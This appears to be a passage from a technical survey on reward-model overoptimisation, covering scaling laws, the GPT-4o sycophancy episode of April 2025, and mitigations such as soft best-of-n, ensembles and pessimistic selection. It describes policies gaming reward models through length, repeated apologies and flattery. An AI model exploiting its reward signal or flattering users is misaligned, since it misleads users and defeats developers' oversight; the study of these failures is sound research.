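Reversing the order of the bottom half of answers lowers the true reward by a couple of points at first but has no effect later, because the policy soon stops giving such answers. Reversing the top half produces the characteristic rise and fall. Yet both reward models order 75% of random pairs correctly. A model with only the top tenth reversed orders 99% of pairs correctly, and the true reward still peaks and declines. *CriticHack* (2026) found a related problem in visual reward models for robots, whose overall results masked errors on the cases that optimisation makes more common.

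The divergence and the distribution of proxy scores are identical across each row, so a developer who watched only those two quantities during training couldn't tell the four reward models apart.

Zhang and colleagues also found that optimising against a reward model that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly soon brings the win rate close to optimal as divergence grows. Their analysis makes the simplifying assumption that equally good answers always get the same score. But real reward models may be weakest on the best answers, because these are rare under the reference policy and so the training data contains few of them.

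The kind of answer also changes as the score rises. Gao and colleagues give the example of length: if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to always favour extra length, and an optimiser then produces answers far longer than any in that data. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this by apologising repeatedly until the training run collapsed.

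### The founding experiment

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of different sizes on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in one set of experiments and PPO in another. The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods.

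Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the errors lower the gold score later.

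For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where the divergence is } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2} \text{ and the gain is } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d^* = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives $n \approx 1{,}400$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
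|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

With these constants, best-of-64 gets 92% of the largest possible gain with less than a twentieth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Going far past the peak lowers quality only slightly but wastes a great deal of computation. The gold score would fall back to its starting level only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples.

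For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where the divergence is } e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)} \text{ and the gain is } \beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants because they appear in an exponent. Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.3, moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, while the same proportional reduction in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 nats to 11.1. The formula can't be right at very small divergences, where it gives an infinite slope, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fit worse or needed an extra constant.

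A toy example shows how the best-of-n formula could arise. Suppose the reward model simply prefers longer answers, and let $z$ be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average. People like some extra length but not too much, so the true reward is $az - bz^2$. If lengths are normally distributed, the tilted policy shifts the average length by some amount $m$, leaves the spread unchanged, and has a divergence of $m^2/2$, which means that $m = \sqrt{2}\,d$. The true reward then rises by

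$$am - bm^2 = \sqrt{2}\,a\,d - 2b\,d^2.$$

This is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to answers moving outside the range where the proxy is reliable, and they attribute part of the difference between the slopes of the proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise. The example doesn't produce the logarithm in the second formula. Reinforcement learning reaches the same score at a much larger divergence than best-of-n, so the two formulas can't be compared at equal divergence.

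The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the gold score followed the curve. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the whole range of the data, so they had no comparable test for it. They also failed to find a good formula for the proxy score, which grows roughly in proportion to $d$, though a straight line does not fit it well.

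### One question at increasing n

These curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues published the best-of-n answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
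| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge. Best-of-10 selects that answer, but best-of-100 selects a description of swirling air instead. The gold score later recovers, but only because of an error in the gold reward model, which scores a pothole higher than a sponge.

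### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation and reached a higher peak. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones, if the trend continues.

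More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, although the constants followed no clear pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better score. Gao and colleagues suspected that any two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. The reversed rankings in the earlier example show why it can't hold in general, since the effect of optimisation depends as much on where the errors fall as on how many there are.

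A larger policy wasn't noticeably better at exploiting the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only these two sizes, both far smaller than current models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

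In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given divergence. It made training level off at a smaller divergence, just as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. These measurements don't support Lambert's claim that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at the same divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings.

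Their synthetic data leaves out labelling errors. The proxy's training labels always matched the gold model, but human labellers can choose answers that only look right. Experiments with human data show a similar divergence between scores. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. As Lambert describes, they optimised a policy against one of the models, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the other. This test detects errors that differ between the two reward models, but not those that both learned from the labellers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

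### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy has a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

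Their theory imagines a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. The developer compares $M$ pairs without knowing which prompt will come up, and then chooses a policy. No policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}.$$

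The proof has two parts, one for each limit:

- **Divergence.** Even a policy that knew every true reward could gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ with a divergence of $K$. This is the gain from tilting on the true reward itself, as in the example without noise.
- **Data.** The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of $N$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

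Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair to rank them all. The policy then chooses the best relevant answer that its divergence budget allows. For large budgets, the gain follows the same formula, with $p\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $1 + 2pM$. The square root halves the logarithm, so the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum.

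Extra data has a small effect because of the logarithm. If $M$ is 300,000 and one answer in a thousand is relevant, the useful divergence budget is about 6.4 nats and the gain is at most $3.6\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise the budget to 8.7 nats and the limit to $4.2\sigma$. In practice, the divergence budget should increase in line with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget wastes some of the information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

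The theory alone doesn't predict a decline. In the construction, the proxy score is the average true reward of an answer given all the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward. Further optimisation against such a proxy doesn't improve the answers, but it doesn't make them worse either. A decline requires a reward model that makes worse estimates from its data, as trained networks do.

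To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts, covering code, mathematics, writing and other topics, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten versions of each proxy on different amounts of this data, from 600 comparisons to the full set. For each version, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

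For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The results were about the same when an approximate tilted policy, built by reweighting the 8,192 answers to each prompt, replaced best-of-n. Adding random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels weakened the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

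There is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In statistical tests with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the two larger proxies, but neither curve was clearly better for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit the smallest proxy slightly better.

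The experiment also differs from practice in that it used no human labels and trained no policies. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice on setting a budget. A developer would also need to know $p$, an abstract quantity that nobody can measure. The gold scores for the four individual prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined weren't normally distributed, which suggests that the formula may hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

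### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model treated this as powerful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

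OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

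An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2, and training starts to make flattery more likely.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and chose to trust the user results. Those results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A test based on such ratings can't reveal that they are a poor guide. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded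 that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The ratings came from real users, who can approve of an answer when they read it even if it serves them badly later. Predicting the ratings more accurately would therefore not have helped, unlike in cases where a network misjudges what its labellers want. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment leaves out this source of error.

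The case is weaker evidence of how the decline happens than the experiments are. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no results that isolate the effect of the ratings. It also published no scores from different stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shorter run with the same signals would have produced a better model.

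## Methods for limiting overoptimisation

The simplest remedy for overoptimisation is to stop when the true reward peaks, but a developer can't tell from the proxy score when that happens. Other methods reduce or delay the decline in true reward. A developer can select less sharply among the sampled answers, lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong, cap how much more likely any answer can become, or improve the reward model. Theorists call many of these methods *pessimism* because they treat a high score as probably too high wherever the reward model is unreliable.

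### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ answers in the usual way, then returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

When $\tau$ is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When $\tau$ is very large, the program picks at random, which is no better than drawing a single answer.

The four answers from the sunset revision example can stand in for four independent draws. Their scores were 0.5, 1.5, 1.9 and 1.7, and the physicist marked them 1, 8, 5 and 9.

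| $\tau$ | Chance of returning the false weather claim | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (best-of-4) | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 6.6 |
| Very large (random choice) | 0.25 | 5.8 |

Best-of-4 always returns the answer with the false claim, because that answer has the highest score. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the two better answers are chosen often enough to raise the average mark to 6.7. A larger $\tau$ also makes the worst answer more likely to be chosen.

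A fixed $\tau$ limits the effect of a large $n$, because the result approaches the tilted policy instead of the highest score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, a bound proved by Aminian and colleagues implies that the divergence stays below 2 nats, however many answers the program draws. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the reward model makes no errors, and softer selection can be better when it does. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a strong and a weak reward model, and a language model as the judge of true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large $n$, and softer selection reduced the fall.

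*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one setting to tune instead of soft best-of-n's two. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. If scores are evenly spread, as percentiles are, the result is almost exactly the tilted policy, with a divergence at most 0.007 nats larger at the same average score.

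Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on best-of-n. With $\mu = 3.67$, it has a win rate of 0.80 at a divergence about 0.001 nats above the minimum, while best-of-4 is about 0.02 nats above it. Best-of-Poisson uses 4.67 answers on average instead of four, and it overoptimises in the same way. Its practical advantage is that a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly, because $\mu$ can take any value.

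### Finding the right strength

*HedgeTune*, from the same paper, chooses $n$, $\tau$ or $\mu$ using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles. If $R(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$, the average true reward under best-of-n is $\int_0^1 R(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$. Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

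$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-n, the condition applies to the answers within a batch, each weighted by its probability of being returned. At the best $\tau$, a higher score is no longer associated with a higher true reward on average with this weighting, so sharper selection would not increase the true reward further.

Solving for a zero slope makes sense only if there is one peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. It can rise and then fall, which is the usual form of reward hacking, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking".

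The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward at percentile $u$ is

$$R(u) = u - \tfrac{4}{15}u^{30} + \tfrac{1}{9}u^{900}.$$

This true reward rises until about the 93rd percentile, then falls, and partly recovers at the very top. Best-of-n turns each $u^k$ into $n/(n+k)$ on average, so the average true reward is 0.85 at $n = 15$, 0.78 at $n = 300$ and 0.84 at $n = 10{,}000$, which means it turns twice as $n$ grows. For best-of-n, the claim holds if the true reward itself turns at most once as the percentile rises. The riddle about the sponge suggests that real prompts can break this condition, since the gold score of the selected answer rose, fell and rose again. A developer with labelled answers should therefore plot the whole estimated curve instead of relying on the first point where the slope is zero.

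Labels are the main expense, so Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that is too costly to run on every answer. The labels need to cover the top of the ranking. At $n = 1{,}000$, most winners come from the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers, and a random sample of 500 labelled answers contains on average only 0.5 answers from that range. A setting tuned on the average over many prompts will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

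Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using an artificial true reward that fell as the proxy score rose among the top answers. When this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\tau$ had a 10% higher true reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a gold reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the gold score peaked and then declined, tuning $n$ or $\mu$ achieved the peak score, and tuning $\tau$ achieved about the same score without the later decline. In runs where the proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, ignoring the proxy worked best.

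Soft selection gives weaker results when the errors vary. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The program sampled 75 possible actions at a time and scored them in a physics simulator with deliberate errors.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 (%) | Safe completion, best soft setting (%) | Constraint violations, best-of-75 (%) | Constraint violations, best soft setting (%) |
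|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Each kind of error had a different best setting. These settings were chosen on the same tasks used to measure the result, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. With 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is also nearly 3 percentage points.

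Another result from the same experiment shows a limit of softer selection. Khattar and colleagues had the program reject every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noise in the object positions, the program still made 95 unsafe choices when selecting from 5 candidates and 161 when selecting from 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe, so no rule can filter them out without other information about which scores are wrong.

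### Lowering scores that may be wrong

One way to limit overoptimisation is to use disagreement between reward models. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average that grows with the disagreement. The last two are pessimistic, because an answer needs a high score from every model to get a high combined score.

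An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If every model learned from the same labellers that longer answers are better, all of them will overrate length. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Suppose the true reward and each model's error both have a variance of 1, and half of the error variance comes from an error common to all the models. With one model, half of any gain in the score is real. Averaging five models raises that share to 62.5%, but adding more models can't raise it above two thirds.

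An ensemble may not rank answers better than a single reward model. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) tested three ensembles on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The ensembles averaged 41.1% to 41.9%, compared with 42.7% for a single reward model. The benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't measure how the ensembles perform under optimisation. Lochab and Zhang also developed a rival method.

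That method, which averaged 46.0%, adds a small network to an existing reward model. The network learns which scores are plausible for an answer, given the reward model's internal representation of it, and the program then moves the score to the most plausible value it can find. To keep extreme scores from passing through unchanged, the program discards any original score outside the range from −2 to 2 and starts the search from a random value in that range. Lochab and Zhang report that the refined scores delayed reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but not that they prevented it.

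*Caution*, which Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, introduced for best-of-n, looks for unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement:

1. The developer picks a layer inside the reward model, which represents each prompt and answer as a list of numbers.
2. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for answers that the language model typically writes.
3. When the program selects an answer, it measures the squared difference between the predictor's output and the layer's.
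4. It subtracts a multiple of this difference from the proxy score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The predictor reproduces the layer well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so a large difference between the two suggests that the answer may also be unlike those the reward model was trained on. The method needs prompts but no labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

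Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $n$ and the accuracy at $n = 512$, in per cent.

| Program selects by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
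|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline in accuracy and raises the peak. Accuracy still ends 1.5 points below its peak by the paper's figures, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with $n$. Two newer reward models also declined on GSM8K without the penalty, so the problem isn't confined to the older reward model used in the main tests.

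On the other two benchmarks, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model's score to the penalty halved the final accuracy. Before using the method on a new task, a developer would need some correct answers to check how much to trust the reward model.

Penalising unfamiliar answers may also have helped because typical answers on these benchmarks follow the required format, so the penalty partly rewards correct formatting. In one published example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format for the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th place and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. On a request for a poem or an original argument, the same penalty could count against the best answers.

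A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's layer more closely, but accuracy at $n = 512$ was generally lower because the predictor also did well on unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguished them. When the predictor was trained to match a random network instead of the reward model, final accuracy was at most 74.9% at any penalty weight.

When a score combines several signals, a developer can also reduce the weight of the least reliable one. Khattar and colleagues refitted the weights on safety and task progress so that the selected actions did best in an accurate simulator. On one group of tasks, chosen because it showed clear reward hacking, the safe completion rate with 75 candidates was 70% for ordinary best-of-n with the original weights and 86% for soft selection with the new weights. But across the 57 cases not used for fitting, the new weights made little difference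 with one kind of error and worsened both safety and completion with another.

### Capping how much more likely an answer can become

The usual KL penalty rises only slightly when very rare answers become much more likely. In the heavy-tailed example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the share of answers scoring above 1,000 rose from one in a billion to one in 100 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats.

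A different measure of distance does limit the harm that errors can do. Write $w(y)$ for the factor by which a policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer, and $e(y)$ for the reward model's error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|e|] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,|e|] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

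Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error on reference answers, and $C$ is the coverage constant of the policy. For the heavy-tailed policy, $C$ is about $0.01^2/10^{-9}$, or 100,000, so a penalty on $C$ rules out this policy.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this bound is close to the best anyone can do. For any method of choosing an answer, there are cases in which it falls short of a target policy with coverage constant $C$ by at least

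$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $C$ is 20 and the typical error is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.11. More computation doesn't help in such cases, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information. A more accurate reward model helps, and so does a reference policy that writes good answers more often.

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm in the same paper, is designed to reach that limit. It aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus $\beta(C-1)/2$, a penalty known as the chi-squared divergence. That policy multiplies each reference probability by

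$$w(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},\ 0\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of score therefore adds a fixed amount to the factor, whereas in the tilted policy it multiplies the factor by a fixed amount.

The program samples from this policy in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ at which the average of $w$ over those answers is 1.
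3. Take answers from the reference policy one at a time and accept each with probability $w$ divided by its largest possible value.
4. Return the first answer that passes, or one more reference draw if none of $n$ answers does.

The poor, fair and good answers from the earlier examples had scores of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.25$, the cut-off is 0.5, which makes the factors 0, 2 and 10. The program rejects every poor answer, accepts a fair one a fifth of the time and always accepts a good one. It therefore returns fair and good answers equally often and needs ten draws on average. After 50 draws, there is a 0.5% chance that it has not accepted an answer. Allowing thousands more draws would barely change the results, whereas best-of-n with that many draws would nearly always return the good answer, or whichever answer the reward model most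 overrates.

Huang and colleagues proved that for a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee on true reward doesn't get worse as $n$ grows, although the true reward itself can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. Choosing the best $\beta$ also requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$. A developer can't observe these directly, so in practice the method needs some labelled data for tuning. *χPO*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, builds the same kind of penalty into preference training.

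In experiments on school maths, harder maths, and questions about maths and chemistry, accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism kept rising with $n$ or levelled off, while best-of-n declined with the weakest reward model. At 8,192 answers, the results were mixed. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, InferenceTimePessimism improved on the reference policy's accuracy by 14.3% on the maths and chemistry questions, compared with 7.6% for best-of-n, but the margins of error were 5 to 6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n was slightly ahead on all three benchmarks. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers also picked the best $\beta$ for their method but kept $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n, whereas a careful developer would tune $n$. Yu and colleagues point out that InferenceTimePessimism struggles to beat best-of-n once $n$ is well chosen.

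### Whether tuned best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can fall short of the limit even with the ideal $n$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall from a target policy is at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the target policy's. The second term grows, because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores too highly. When $C$ is small, the best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall of the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the limit is of the order of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.046 compared with 0.01. Best-of-n does worse because $n$ controls both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model, so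 a developer can't increase one without the other.

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two papers measure both success and error differently.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
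|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate by true reward |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error on reference answers | Share of pairs of reference answers in the wrong order, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ |
| Best-of-n with the ideal $n$ | Can fall short of the limit | Reaches the limit, up to a logarithm |
| Term that grows with $n$ | $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$ | $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ |

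Which of two policies is better can depend on whether they are judged by average true reward or by win rate. Suppose a model's ordinary answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one answer in 1,000 is a breakthrough with a true reward of 100. Policy A always returns an ordinary answer at the 99th percentile. Policy B returns a breakthrough half the time and otherwise an ordinary answer at the 90th percentile. A averages 0.99 and B averages about 50, yet A has the higher win rate, 99% compared with 95%. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-n rely on rare answers with very high rewards. Sriraman and Block explain that missing such answers hardly lowers the win rate.

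Doubling all of a reward model's scores can greatly increase its squared error but doesn't change its pairwise error, because every pair stays in the same order. Best-of-n uses only that order, and a reward model trained on pairwise choices never learns the size of the true reward directly. For best-of-n, it is therefore more natural to assume a small pairwise error than a small squared error, but a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward.

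The dispute mostly disappears when answers are simply right or wrong, because the win rate then rises and falls with the average reward. Both analyses find tuned best-of-n close to optimal in this case, and Huang and colleagues say this is probably why their algorithm had so little advantage on maths problems. Win rate seems the better measure for chat answers that people compare in pairs. However, it works poorly when a few answers could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer counts as just one lost comparison.

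In both analyses, best-of-n gets worse when $n$ is too large. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is terrible but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. It then orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The chance that best-of-n returns a terrible answer is 1.6% at $n = 16$, 63% at $n = 1{,}000$ and over 99.9% at $n = 10{,}000$. These terrible answers lower the average reward and the win rate.

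Sriraman and Block propose fixing this by returning a random answer from the top $1/M$ of the $n$ draws instead of the best one. With $M = 16$ and 10,000 draws, the program picks at random from the top 625 answers. About ten of those are terrible, so the user gets a terrible answer about 1.6% of the time, and drawing more answers doesn't change this rate. They prove that the method's win rate also reaches the limit and that its guarantee doesn't worsen as $n$ grows. InferenceTimePessimism can have a far lower win rate.

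With this fix, developers still have to tune $M$, which has the same role as $n$ in best-of-n. The fix mainly helps those who want to use a large $n$ without risking a decline. Sriraman and Block, who ran no experiments, expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common where that protection isn't needed.

### Retraining the reward model

All the methods so far leave the reward model's ranking errors in place. Retraining aims to remove the errors that optimisation has found. In its simplest form, it alternates between two kinds of training:

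1. Optimise the policy against the current reward model for a limited time.
2. Sample answers from the optimised policy and have people compare them.
3. Train the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
4. Continue optimising the policy against the new reward model.

New comparisons are more useful when they come from the optimised policy. In the example above, 10,000 random pairs of reference answers would include about 20 that compare a terrible answer with a sound one. If the answers came from best-of-1,000 sampling instead, about 4,650 pairs would. The labellers would see the problem immediately, and the reward model would have many examples to learn from.

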